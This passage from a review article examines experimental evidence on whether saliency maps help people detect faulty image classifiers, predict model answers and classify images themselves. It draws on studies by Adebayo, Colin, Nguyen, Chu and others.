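| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only the answers rated the faulty model no lower than the sound one, and those who had been warned rated it higher. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model 3 instead of 4, with or without the warning. This is a benefit over the AI-only baseline, although the paper reports it as statistically significant only for people without the warning. One would expect the reverse, since a warning should make a suspicious map easier to interpret.

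Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps were ineffective, because a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only people who had the warning and saw TCAV scores gave ratings below 3. The maps made people somewhat more cautious about a faulty model, but not cautious enough to keep it from being deployed. A lower rating doesn't prove that someone found the fault, since a confusing map could also make them hesitate.

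### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

The warning matters because looking for a known fault is different from looking for an unknown one. Suppose a network estimates children's bone age from X-ray images of the hand, and has learned to answer "pre-puberty" whenever a certain hospital's tag appears in the image. An engineer who suspects the tag can pick images that contain it, compute the maps for "pre-puberty" and check whether they highlight the tag. Without this suspicion, an engineer may look only at images that have no tag, or at maps for another class, and these would not show the problem.

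*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty with a classifier for sheep and cows that had learned to rely on a coloured patch in the training images. When the classifier mistook a sheep for a cow, a Grad-CAM map of that photograph could not reveal the cause, because the photograph contained no patch. The patch became visible only when the researchers traced the error to the most influential training image and mapped the influence of that image's pixels.

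Adebayo and colleagues tested both situations by planting a signal in the training images of one class: a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model depended on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model faulty if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of these images to the signal's class, and sound if it did so for fewer than 10 per cent.

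When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the faulty models' maps did highlight it, but the sound models' maps often highlighted it too. The next table shows how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Bone age: faulty model | Bone age: sound model | Dog breeds: faulty model | Dog breeds: sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
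| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

There is a gap between the two models for bone age but almost none for dog breeds, where Gradient's maps for the sound model are closer to the ideal than its maps for the faulty one. An engineer who takes a bright tag as proof of a fault would therefore raise many false alarms. If a signal can be added to an image, engineers can test for it more directly by adding it and checking whether the model's answer changes, as the researchers did to verify their own models. This test requires no map, but the engineer must know what to add.

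For unknown signals, the researchers compared the maps of faulty and sound models on images without the tag. With three of the four methods, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. But the maps did not highlight the tag, since it was absent from these images, and an engineer who has only the faulty model has no other maps to compare. The background blur was hard to detect in every setting, even for someone who knew about it, because it has no distinct shape for a map to highlight.

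*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes another way to score explanations when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Such a score can show that an explanation contains traces of a fault, but not whether a person would notice them.

The husky case lies between the two extremes, because the person has no firm suspicion but the misleading feature is visible in the images at hand. Snow appears behind wolves often enough to turn up in almost any sample. A person would have to be lucky or look at a great many maps to find a hospital tag that appears in one image out of a thousand.

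### When people misread the maps

Experiments by other teams also had mixed results. Been Kim and colleagues (2018), who introduced TCAV, asked people whether a model had relied on the content of a picture or on a caption printed in it. According to Müller, people could not always tell from saliency maps. The false alarms in the tag experiment suggest a possible reason. If a map highlights both the picture and the caption, people have to judge which mattered more, and the caption can be bright even if the model makes little use of it. Kim also worked on both studies by Adebayo and colleagues, so these critical results are not fully independent.

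Achtibat and colleagues (2023) also asked people whether a model relied on an artefact in the data. Müller reports that Grad-CAM maps helped, while people who saw Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. This agrees with the dog classifier study, where Integrated Gradients was the only method that did not lower ratings of the faulty model. A large Grad-CAM blob over an artefact is probably easier to notice than the scattered pixels of Integrated Gradients, but neither study tested this explanation separately from others.

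Maps helped people more in recognising that a model relied on the artefact than in recognising that it did not. A highlight on the artefact seems enough to show that the model relies on it, but a few maps without that highlight leave open whether the model uses the artefact in other images. People did better when they saw the maps alongside similar example images from the data, which gave them an idea of what the model had detected in the highlighted area.

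Maps did better in the bias-detection experiments by Colin and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues (2023), but those experiments measured how well people could predict a biased model's answers. The ratings of the dog classifiers show that this is a different task from deciding that a model is unfit for use.

### What developers do with the maps

Unlike the participants in these experiments, who had a few images and one question to answer, professional developers have thousands of images and must decide for themselves what to investigate. Balayn and colleagues (2022) and Sun and colleagues (2023) interviewed developers about this work, and Müller summarises both studies. The developers used saliency maps to form and test hypotheses about the features a model relied on, spot cases where it used an implausible part of the image, and work out why it failed under changed conditions. The maps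 also reminded them that a model can be faulty even when its answers are correct.

Some also made the characteristic mistake of stopping their search once they had found one plausible fault, often on the basis of only a few examples. People who stop there don't know whether the fault affects the whole dataset or whether there are others. Saliency maps make this mistake easy because each map covers a single image. Ten maps with a highlighted watermark look like a pattern, but they could be ten exceptions among 50,000 images.

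Some developers in the study by Balayn and colleagues also assumed the highlighted features were relevant if the model's answer was correct and irrelevant if it was wrong. This is a poor rule, since the husky classifier used the snow in both cases. In the study by Sun and colleagues, working with the maps took considerable effort, and developers who found a fault did not always know how to fix it. They could collect new images, crop the old ones or change the model, but a map doesn't show which of these would work.

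The developers found explanations of the whole model more useful for understanding the large majority of correct answers, and used saliency maps mainly for the errors. This suggests that it is sensible to use an overview of the model to find a suspicious group of images, and then use saliency maps to help examine it.

But interviews have no baseline, so they can't show whether the developers would have found fewer faults, or taken longer, without maps. The developers might have noticed a watermark just as quickly by sorting the errors and looking at the photographs.

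### Newer models and automatic searches

The husky classifier and the dog classifiers used convolutional networks. Much of the newer work concerns vision transformers and vision-language models. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, called tokens, and relate each patch to the others. Vision-language models process images together with text. In this newer work, software, rather than a person, often searches for faults.

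*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) computes maps of how strongly each token influences the model's answer and turns them into scores for spurious correlations. It uses the roughly 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have drawn a box around the main object. Sorting images by such a score addresses one of the developers' problems by letting them start with the most suspicious cases in the entire collection instead of a handful of examples. But someone still has to decide whether evidence outside the box, such as water around a ship, is a faulty shortcut or useful context.

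*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) describes an automatic search for attributes that a vision-language model wrongly associates with a class, such as a computer mouse with a laptop or a fork with apple pie. The researchers separately removed the attributes identified by the search and by human supervision, then measured the model's accuracy on images unlike its training data. The automatic search did about as well as human supervision or better. The paper also criticises human supervision as expensive and prone to false positives, which the maps in the tag experiment produced too.

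*SpurLens* (2025) uses people only to check the software's work. The method searches for misleading cues in multimodal language models by ranking images according to whether an object detector finds the cue in them. Human annotators agreed with the detector on about 93 per cent of the highest- and lowest-ranked images from COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. When the researchers replaced the detector's judgments with human ones for 20 object-cue pairs, the estimated effects of the cues were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.988. These results validate the automatic measurement, but they do not show whether people find more of these cues with a saliency map than without one.

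Some recent studies give people a more active role. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students took part in six debugging sessions with models that base their answers on a list of concepts. The students marked the concepts they considered spurious, which the researchers could then remove before retraining the model. This resembles the TCAV condition more than a search with saliency maps, because the students could judge each concept directly instead of inferring it from a coloured region.

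*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tested saliency maps with 200 participants from 21 countries. Each participant saw 31 images, each with at least two objects, and had to infer which object a map was meant to highlight. The experiment compared maps from a standard attribution method with and without a proposed correction, but had no condition without a map. Identifying the intended object is also easier than finding a fault, because people looking for a fault aren't told which objects to consider.

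## Do saliency maps help people predict a model's answers?

Predicting a model's answers tests understanding more broadly than finding a fault does, because people who have worked out the rule a model follows should be able to apply it to new images. In experiments from 2018 to 2022, saliency maps improved these predictions for some models and images, made no detectable difference for others and sometimes made them worse. Colin and colleagues found the clearest contrast when they ran the same procedure with three classifiers and saw a benefit with two.

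### Learning a model's rule from 15 images

Each classifier chose between two classes. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. They did this three times, for a total of 15 examples and 21 predictions. During each test they could look back at the latest five examples, which reduced the role of memory. Participants never saw the true class of an image.

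Six groups saw maps during training, with a different attribution method for each group. A seventh group saw maps of bottom-up saliency, which are unrelated to the classifier, and an eighth saw no maps. Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 crowdworkers and analysed the 723 who passed the screening, about 30 per group for each classifier. The screening included a practice session that checked whether people could use a map to infer a model's rule, so the results describe attentive people who already knew how to read the maps.

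The study's Utility score is the average accuracy over the three tests with maps, divided by the average without them. For example, people who trained with Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves predicted 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of the answers correctly, an average of 82.5 per cent. The group without maps averaged 61.6 per cent, so Grad-CAM's Utility is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. The table gives all the scores, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences from the group without maps.

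| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean accuracy) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Bottom-up saliency | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

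Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes.

The husky classifier relied on the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. It misclassified half of the images in the experiment, so someone who named the animal in each image would have predicted only half of its answers correctly. Grad-CAM's advantage was about 20 percentage points in all three tests, which suggests that people without maps were not close to discovering the rule.

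Colin and colleagues chose leaves from the birch and spindle families because the outline of a leaf does not separate the two, so people had to notice finer details, such as the veins or the leaf margin. The advantage of the maps shrank with training. People with Gradient maps scored 83.2 per cent in the first test, against 70.1 per cent without maps, but by the third test the scores were 82.4 and 78.6 per cent. The maps seem to have helped people find the relevant details sooner, and longer training might have closed the gap.

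The third classifier, a standard network trained on ImageNet, often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Again, half of the answers people saw were wrong. No attribution method made people more accurate than the group without maps, and the differences between the eight groups were small enough to be due to chance.

### Why the foxes were different

Colin and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that a saliency map shows where a model's evidence lies but not what that evidence is, a limitation Müller also stresses. The location is enough to reveal the husky classifier's bias. But maps that highlight the ears of both fox species do little to help people tell the two apart.

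To test this idea, the researchers cut out the regions that each method highlighted and measured how similar the two classes looked within them. Their similarity score was 1 minus LPIPS, an automatic measure that approximates human judgments of visual difference. Scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and from 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across all the methods and datasets, higher similarity went with lower Utility. Two rival explanations had less support. The fox maps were not noticeably more complex than the others, and they were no less faithful to the model by the usual automated scores.

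Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop helping once similarity passes a threshold, but their leaf data do not fit a strict threshold. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, slightly above the highest value for the foxes, and still produced a significant benefit. The study also had only three pairs of classes, so it is hard to separate the effect of similarity from other differences between the classifiers.

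A more direct test is to give people the missing information. Fel and colleagues did this in *CRAFT* (2022), the paper that Müller's review dates to 2023. Their method looks for concepts, which are visual patterns that recur across images of a class. It cuts the images into crops, passes them through the network and collects the resulting activations in a matrix *A*, with one row per crop. It then approximates this matrix by two smaller ones with no negative values:

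$$A \approx UW^{\top}$$

*W* contains the concepts, and *U* gives the strength of each concept in each crop. To estimate a concept's importance, the method varies the values in *U* and measures how much the model's output changes. In the experiment, people saw crops that illustrated the concepts and maps of where each concept appeared in an image.

With huskies and wolves, these explanations raised Utility to 1.53 and average accuracy to 94 per cent. With the leaves, Utility was 1.15, barely higher than with the best saliency maps. With the foxes, where the missing information should have mattered most, Utility was only 0.87. Showing the concepts without the maps gave 0.88, and an older concept method gave 0.78.

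This result weakens the explanation but does not refute it. The crops may not have shown the difference the classifier used, or its mistakes may have followed no rule that people could learn from 15 images. The group without maps averaged 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and no other group did noticeably better. Until some form of training or explanation helps people predict the classifier's answers for the foxes, the experiment cannot show that saliency maps failed because they lack a particular kind of information.

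### One set of results, counted twice

*CRAFT* adds evidence about concepts but none about saliency maps. Its figures for the group without maps, the bottom-up maps and all six attribution methods match those of Colin and colleagues exactly in every test, so it evidently reused their data. Müller counts the two papers as six separate studies and codes the fox experiment as a null effect in one and a negative effect in the other.

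The groups shown maps from five of the six attribution methods scored below the group without maps, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so this is better described as a null effect than as harm. The maps may still make people's predictions worse, since groups of about 30 people could easily be too small to detect a moderate drop.

Counting the shared data once leaves 27 studies with AI-focused tasks, of which 17 found a benefit, so the share is still 63 per cent. But the evidence that maps don't help people understand a model's confusions now comes from three experiments instead of four, two of which are in the same paper.

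### Guessing the wrong label

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) showed crowdworkers an image with its correct label and told them that an algorithm had mislabeled it. They then had to pick the algorithm's label from five options. The other four were random labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

People in the map condition saw five maps of each image at once. One came from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from ExtremalPerturb, which searches for a small region sufficient to preserve the model's answer. The ExtremalPerturb maps left 20, 40 or 50 per cent of the image visible and covered the rest in black.

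In the first experiment, people guessed 73 per cent of the labels correctly with maps and 81 per cent without them. But the two conditions used different images, and most workers took part in both. A second experiment used the same 200 images in both conditions, with different workers in each. Accuracy was again lower with maps, at 63 per cent compared with 73 per cent without them.

Shen and Huang also sorted the images by the apparent cause of the model's mistake. The table shows the results of the second experiment, and asterisks mark significant differences.

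| Apparent cause of the mistake | Images | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It named another object in the image | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84%* |
| It relied on the background or context | 18 | 41% | 59%* |
| The label in the dataset was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Nearly all of the net loss came from classes that look alike. Colin and colleagues' argument explains why maps would be useless for these images, but not why they would do harm. One possibility, which the experiment did not test, is that people without maps simply chose the option that most resembled the object. This works well and is easy when the alternatives are random. Maps may have distracted people from doing this, for instance by prompting them to search the highlighted area for something else.

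People were less accurate with maps when predicting mistakes based on background, at 41 per cent compared with 59 per cent without them. The category had only 18 images, but the first experiment showed a similar drop, from 75 to 54 per cent. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that maps help when location is informative. In one example, the model answered "shower curtain" for a picture of a bathroom without one. A map that highlights the room should make this mistake easier to guess, much as a highlight on snow reveals that the husky classifier relies on snow.

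The procedure may be partly responsible. Five conflicting maps could confuse people even if one of them alone would have helped. People also had little chance to learn a rule, because the images came from all over ImageNet and each task concerned a single mistake, whereas in the husky experiment the same background reappeared across the examples. Maps that highlight informative locations may help only when people see enough related cases to recognise the pattern.

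### Noticing a feature without predicting the answer

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, recorded what people noticed and how well they predicted a network's answers. Each of the 64 participants, who had a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. Each photograph came with 12 similar examples: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections.

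Half of the participants saw saliency maps beside the examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the network's output, layer by layer, to assign each pixel a relevance score. The experiment also varied whether participants saw the network's scores for the examples.

The maps changed what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 84 per cent of these were things a map can point to, such as legs, tails and outlines. Without maps, 55 per cent were, and people mentioned backgrounds and colours more often.

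Predictions improved much less, from 55.1 to 60.7 per cent correct. The difference is just significant (*p* = 0.045), but it amounts to less than one more correct prediction per person over 14 photographs. Showing the network's scores had no significant effect.

Alqaraawi and colleagues give several reasons why noticing a feature may not be enough to predict a network's answer. A map that highlights a horse's legs doesn't show how far the score would fall if grass hid them, or whether the legs count for as much from another angle. Brightness and contrast also affect the answer but have no location that a map could highlight, so people may forget to consider them. When the network had missed an animal, the maps usually highlighted very little, because a map of the evidence for "cat" cannot show which evidence was lacking.

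People also overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right in 67 per cent of cases when it was right in 43 per cent. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79 per cent of its correct detections, 47 per cent of its false detections and 37 per cent of its misses. The paper's conclusion, in a passage about people who had maps, gives higher figures of 49 per cent for false detections and 44 per cent for misses. If these figures describe the groups with maps, people without maps predicted only about 30 per cent of the misses, and almost all the benefit of maps came from images the network got wrong. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design cannot support firm comparisons between kinds of outcome.

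### Expecting the AI to agree

People may overestimate a classifier because they themselves find the images easy. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Their 631 participants saw photographs with two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one a network had chosen. The network was wrong in two thirds of the trials, and participants received no feedback.

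Someone who recognises every object and assumes the network does too would predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors, or 33 per cent of its answers overall. The 76 people who worked without explanations came fairly close to this pattern, predicting 85.3 per cent of the correct answers but only 32.5 per cent of the errors.

Yang and colleagues chose their explanations by simulating a learner. For an image *d\** with the network's answer *y\**, the probability of selecting a set of examples *τ* depends on how likely the simulated learner *f_L* is to give that answer after seeing them:

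$$P_T(\{\tau\}\mid y^*, d^*) \propto f_L(y^*\mid d^*, \{\tau\})$$

Saliency maps apply the same idea to pixels. Each pixel's brightness shows how likely the simulated learner is to reach the network's answer when that pixel is visible. This method is equivalent to RISE, an existing attribution method that covers images with random masks.

| | No explanation | Maps and helpful examples |
|---|---|---|
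| Network's correct answers predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Network's errors predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All answers predicted | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanations helped people anticipate errors but made them slightly worse at anticipating correct answers, so much of the overall gain depends on how often the network was wrong. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the first two rows, gives both kinds of answer equal weight and rises only from 58.9 to 61.4 per cent. If these rates held for a network that was right more than about 64 per cent of the time, the explanations would lower people's overall accuracy. For a network that is right 79 per cent of the time, like the classifier in Shen and Huang's study, overall accuracy would fall from about 74 per cent without explanations to about 71 per cent with them.

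The table combines the effects of maps and examples. When Yang and colleagues separated them, they found that maps helped people detect errors in familiar categories, while examples helped people predict correct answers in unfamiliar ones. This fits the idea of belief projection. In one trial, the network classified a picture of a barn as "flagpole". Most people know what a barn looks like, so a map that highlights the weathervane more than the building gives them a reason to doubt that the network will answer "barn". Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier has no such expectation to correct, and learns more from photographs of the two breeds.

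Müller summarises two further studies that found a similar pattern. In Yang and colleagues' later experiment (2022), maps improved predictions mainly when the AI was wrong. Folke and colleagues (2021) found that maps helped people foresee errors, particularly on adversarial images, which mislead a model. For ordinary images that the AI classified correctly, the maps made predictions worse. Folke also worked on the 2021 study by Yang and colleagues, so this support is not fully independent.

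Belief projection may also explain some of the other results. A highlight on snow contradicts the assumption that a classifier recognises huskies as people do, but a highlight on a fox's face is what people would expect from a classifier that recognises the fox correctly, so it doesn't warn them of a mistake. Shen and Huang told all participants in advance that the answer was wrong, so there was no false expectation for the maps to correct. No experiment has compared these situations directly, but this reading explains more of the results than location alone. It also implies that maps can improve people's predictions by making them more suspicious of a model, without teaching them how it works.

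### Questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as "What colour is the umbrella?" Müller's summaries of studies on this task show no more consistent a benefit from saliency maps than his summaries of studies with classifiers. In two experiments by Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), maps did not help people predict what a model would answer or whether it would be right, and sometimes made their predictions less accurate. Park and colleagues (2018), however, found that maps helped people predict whether the answer would be right. In the study by Alipour and colleagues (2020), maps helped only when the model was wrong.

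Ray and colleagues (2019) asked people to work out which image a model had picked. Maps improved performance in one experiment, but only when participants had rated them as excellent. In a second experiment, good maps made no difference and bad ones worsened performance.

Showing location also has limits when people try to predict a model's answer, since a highlighted umbrella does not show which colour the model will name. Lerman and colleagues (2021) found that maps of individual objects were less helpful than explanations of how the objects relate to one another, which give information about content.

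In a later study by Ray and colleagues (2021), people tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted a relevant region. Maps alone did not improve their predictions of whether the model would be right, but their predictions improved when they also saw a second map marking the areas the model had probably processed incorrectly.

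## Do saliency maps help people classify images or learn to?

It is mostly people who build or check models who need to predict a model's answers. Most other users want to know what an image shows, such as which bird it is or whether a retina contains fluid. A saliency map could help them decide when shown with the AI's answer, or it could teach them what to look for so that they do better later without a map. In the experiments below, which date from 2018 to 2023, maps shown during a decision helped little or not at all with everyday objects, dog breeds and faces, but learners who received maps as feedback usually scored higher on a later test.

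### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of maps as a decision aid. They asked 320 laypeople to judge whether ResNet-34 had labelled images correctly. This convolutional network classifies 73 per cent of ImageNet's images correctly. Half of the participants judged labels from all 1,000 classes, and the other half judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the label and saw three photographs that the network had correctly and confidently assigned to that class. They then saw the image to be judged, with the network's label and confidence score.

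Each set of images had five groups of 30 to 35 people. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, one from Grad-CAM, one from Extremal Perturbation (which Shen and Huang also used) and one from the program that highlights the most prominent object. The fifth group saw the three training images of the predicted class most similar to the picture, as measured by the network's internal features.

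The network mislabeled two thirds of the images, so someone who accepted every label would have been right only a third of the time. Half of the mislabeled images were adversarial, meaning that their pixels had been changed very slightly to mislead the network. The table shows the average share of correct decisions, and asterisks mark results significantly below those of the group that saw no explanation.

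| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7%* |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2%* |

On ImageNet, no heatmap changed accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, but the groups were so small that a true gain of three points could easily have gone undetected. On the dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy by five points.

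### Where the gain on everyday objects came from

Heatmaps look more helpful when the mix of images is realistic. Nguyen and colleagues also report accuracy without the adversarial images, reweighted to match ImageNet. By this measure, a rule that accepts every label above a confidence threshold was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8 per cent, and those who also saw a Grad-CAM map reached 88.8 per cent. Taken at face value, the map contributed half of the improvement over the threshold rule.

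Nearly all of this contribution came from easy images that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. People accepted 92.2 per cent of these labels without a map and 98.0 per cent with Grad-CAM. Because such images make up well over half of the total, this difference is enough to raise overall accuracy by almost four points. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the gain is the difference between roughly eight mistakes without a map and two with Grad-CAM.

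Heatmaps of the most prominent object also produced about half the gain, although they contain no information about the network. A highlight on the object may reassure people that an obviously correct label is correct. This reassurance is useful when the AI is usually right, but it doesn't require an explanation of the AI.

### Why dog breeds were harder

The next table, which again excludes the adversarial images, shows how often people accepted a correct label and how often they rejected a wrong one.

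| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet: correct accepted | ImageNet: wrong rejected | Dogs: correct accepted | Dogs: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Most prominent object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Similar training images | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

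On dog images, Extremal Perturbation made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong labels. They accepted four percentage points more of the correct labels but rejected nine points fewer of the wrong ones. Heatmaps of the most prominent object instead led people to reject more labels of both kinds. These heatmaps often covered the whole dog or something irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that their poor quality made people more inclined to reject labels, which happened to improve their results on wrong ones.

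The same problem appeared with the adversarial dogs, where people did best with only the confidence score. Judging by the published averages, this group rejected about 68 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with 65 per cent for Grad-CAM, 59 per cent for Extremal Perturbation and 58 per cent for similar training images. In one example, the network had labelled a collie "Shetland sheepdog", a smaller, similar-looking breed. Both attribution methods highlighted the face. The highlighting makes the label seem well founded, but it does not show how a collie's face differs from a Shetland sheepdog's.

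Similar training images have the same weakness when the breeds look alike, because photographs of the wrong breed also resemble the dog. They work better on ImageNet. When the network misclassified a bee-eater as a lorikeet, for instance, photographs of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, a comparison that a heatmap of the bird cannot provide.

Whether people saw only the confidence score or a heatmap as well, they were less accurate on a realistic mix of dog photographs than the automatic rule, which was right 81.1 per cent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to laypeople's limited knowledge of dogs. But people in the group without explanations were about as accurate on breeds they said they knew (61.9 per cent) as on the others (61.6 per cent), probably because they did not know what separates a breed from its closest lookalike.

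The study also included 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0 per cent on ImageNet, and the six who saw similar training images averaged 76.7 per cent. None of the 11 worked without an explanation, so these results can't show whether the maps helped. They suggest that understanding how Grad-CAM works doesn't make its maps much more useful for naming objects, but five people are too few to be sure.

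Maps that located the object more accurately were hardly more useful either. Three common automatic scores measure whether a heatmap's highlights fall inside a box a person drew around the object. Nguyen and colleagues compared these scores with how often people judged the same images correctly. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of images.

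### Guessing ages with genuine and faulty maps

In the experiments with objects and dogs, people could only accept or reject a label, but participants in the age-guessing trial by Chu and colleagues could move their own guess as close to the model's as they liked. The table gives the average error for most of the groups. The margin of error is about half a year in each direction.

| What people saw with the photograph | Average error in years |
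|---|---|
| Nothing else | 10.0 |
| The model's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and a genuine map | 8.0 |
| The guess and a map from a faulty model | 8.5 |
| The guess and random blobs | 8.7 |
| The guess and random blobs, without a statement of the model's accuracy | 8.0 |
| The guess, presented as coming from a fallible teammate called Pat | 8.0 |
| A genuine map without the guess | 9.7 |
| A summary of what the maps highlight, without the guess | 9.4 |

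Seeing the model's guess reduced people's error by more than a year and a half. Adding the genuine saliency map reduced it by another 0.4 years, which was not statistically significant. Giving the model a name and a cartoon face had the same effect as adding the map, and so did showing random blobs when people were not told how accurate the model was.

The faulty maps tested whether an explanation can warn people not to trust a model. Neither kind significantly reduced agreement with the model's guesses, even when those guesses were poor, though a map that highlights the wall behind someone's head should make people doubt the model. Some participants had noticed the problem. One described the highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall", and another went along with the guesses because the ages seemed mostly right.

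That decision was not unreasonable, because the guesses still came from the good model, and people who lost confidence in it over a faulty map would probably have become less accurate. The trial therefore shows that people may ignore an implausible map when the answers look plausible. It didn't test what they would do if the answers were as bad as the map.

Chu and colleagues gave participants only a short guide to reading the maps and acknowledge that extensive training might have changed the results. They add that in earlier studies of another task, such training did not improve performance when people could also see the model's predictions.

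### Why neither easy nor hard tasks left much to add

A saliency map can improve a decision if people would otherwise look in the wrong place and would know how to use what they saw in the right one. Neither the easy nor the hard tasks met both conditions. People can find everyday objects, such as a lighthouse or a lorikeet, without a map. Müller suggests that people know where to look on a face but not how to estimate age from the wrinkles they see. Comments in the age trial support this, since participants reported studying the highlighted wrinkles but did not guess much better. People classifying dog breeds often lacked the knowledge to interpret what they saw.

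Müller summarises two further null results from 2021. Qi and colleagues asked people to sort pictures of very similar birds into groups, and people could not reproduce the AI's grouping with standard saliency maps. Knapič and colleagues studied medical decision support and found no benefit in a task that Müller classes as simple. In the HIVE study, Kim, Meister and colleagues found a benefit for both birds and everyday objects, but only compared with random guessing.

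If this explanation is right, maps should help most with tasks of intermediate difficulty. Data from Nguyen and colleagues weakly support this. On images for which the network's confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6, Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 52.4 to 58.1 per cent for dogs and from 73.6 to 75.2 per cent for ImageNet. But that range measures the network's confidence, not how hard the images were for people. On the hardest dog images, accuracy was 5.4 points lower with Grad-CAM than without it, so some of these differences may be noise.

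The explanation also has exceptions. In Haag's meta-analysis, the experiments on identifying edible mushrooms and on recognising cities from street photographs reported benefits over AI advice alone, and most laypeople find mushrooms hard to judge. Perhaps the maps pointed to features people could interpret, such as a ring on the stem, but this would need a direct test.

In the age trial, Chu and colleagues went through 200 maps by hand and counted how often the model relied on each part of the face. They told one group, which never saw the model's guesses, that the most important regions were the areas around the eyes and lines anywhere on the face, followed by the mouth and nose. After adjustment for differences between photographs and participants, this group's error was 1.2 years lower than that of people working unaided. Seeing the model's guesses reduced error by 1.8 years. The maps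 for individual photographs had no significant effect when people saw them without the guesses.

So a general rule about where to look may be more useful than a separate map for each picture. The trial had no group that received advice from another source, so any sensible tip about wrinkles might have worked as well. People also saw a reminder of the rule beside every photograph, so the result doesn't show that they had learned it.

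### Maps as feedback for learners

In teaching experiments, people see the maps during training but not during the test. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught crowdworkers to recognise five species of butterfly, three kinds of retinal scan (healthy, swollen or with fluid under the retina) and three handwritten Chinese characters. About 40 people took part in each version of each course.

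Learners classified 20 images, one at a time. After each choice, half of the versions showed only the correct class, while the others also showed a saliency map that alternated with the plain image every half second. Learners then classified 20 new images without maps or feedback, and their accuracy on these was the outcome measure.

The maps came from Class Activation Mapping, a predecessor of Grad-CAM that takes the weights of the feature maps directly from the network's final layer. They always explained the true class, even when the network predicted another. The researchers also removed teaching images that the best of their simple classifiers got wrong. Learners therefore never had to judge whether a label was correct, which was the difficulty for people judging dog breeds.

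Some learners received randomly chosen images. For others, an algorithm selected the images by simulating a learner who holds one rule at a time and may switch to another when the feedback contradicts it. The older algorithm, STRICT, considers only labels. The new one, EXPLAIN, also prefers typical images and clear maps. It measures how unclear a map *e* is by its entropy, averaged over all *J* pixels:

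$$\mathrm{diff}(e) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e(j)\log e(j)$$

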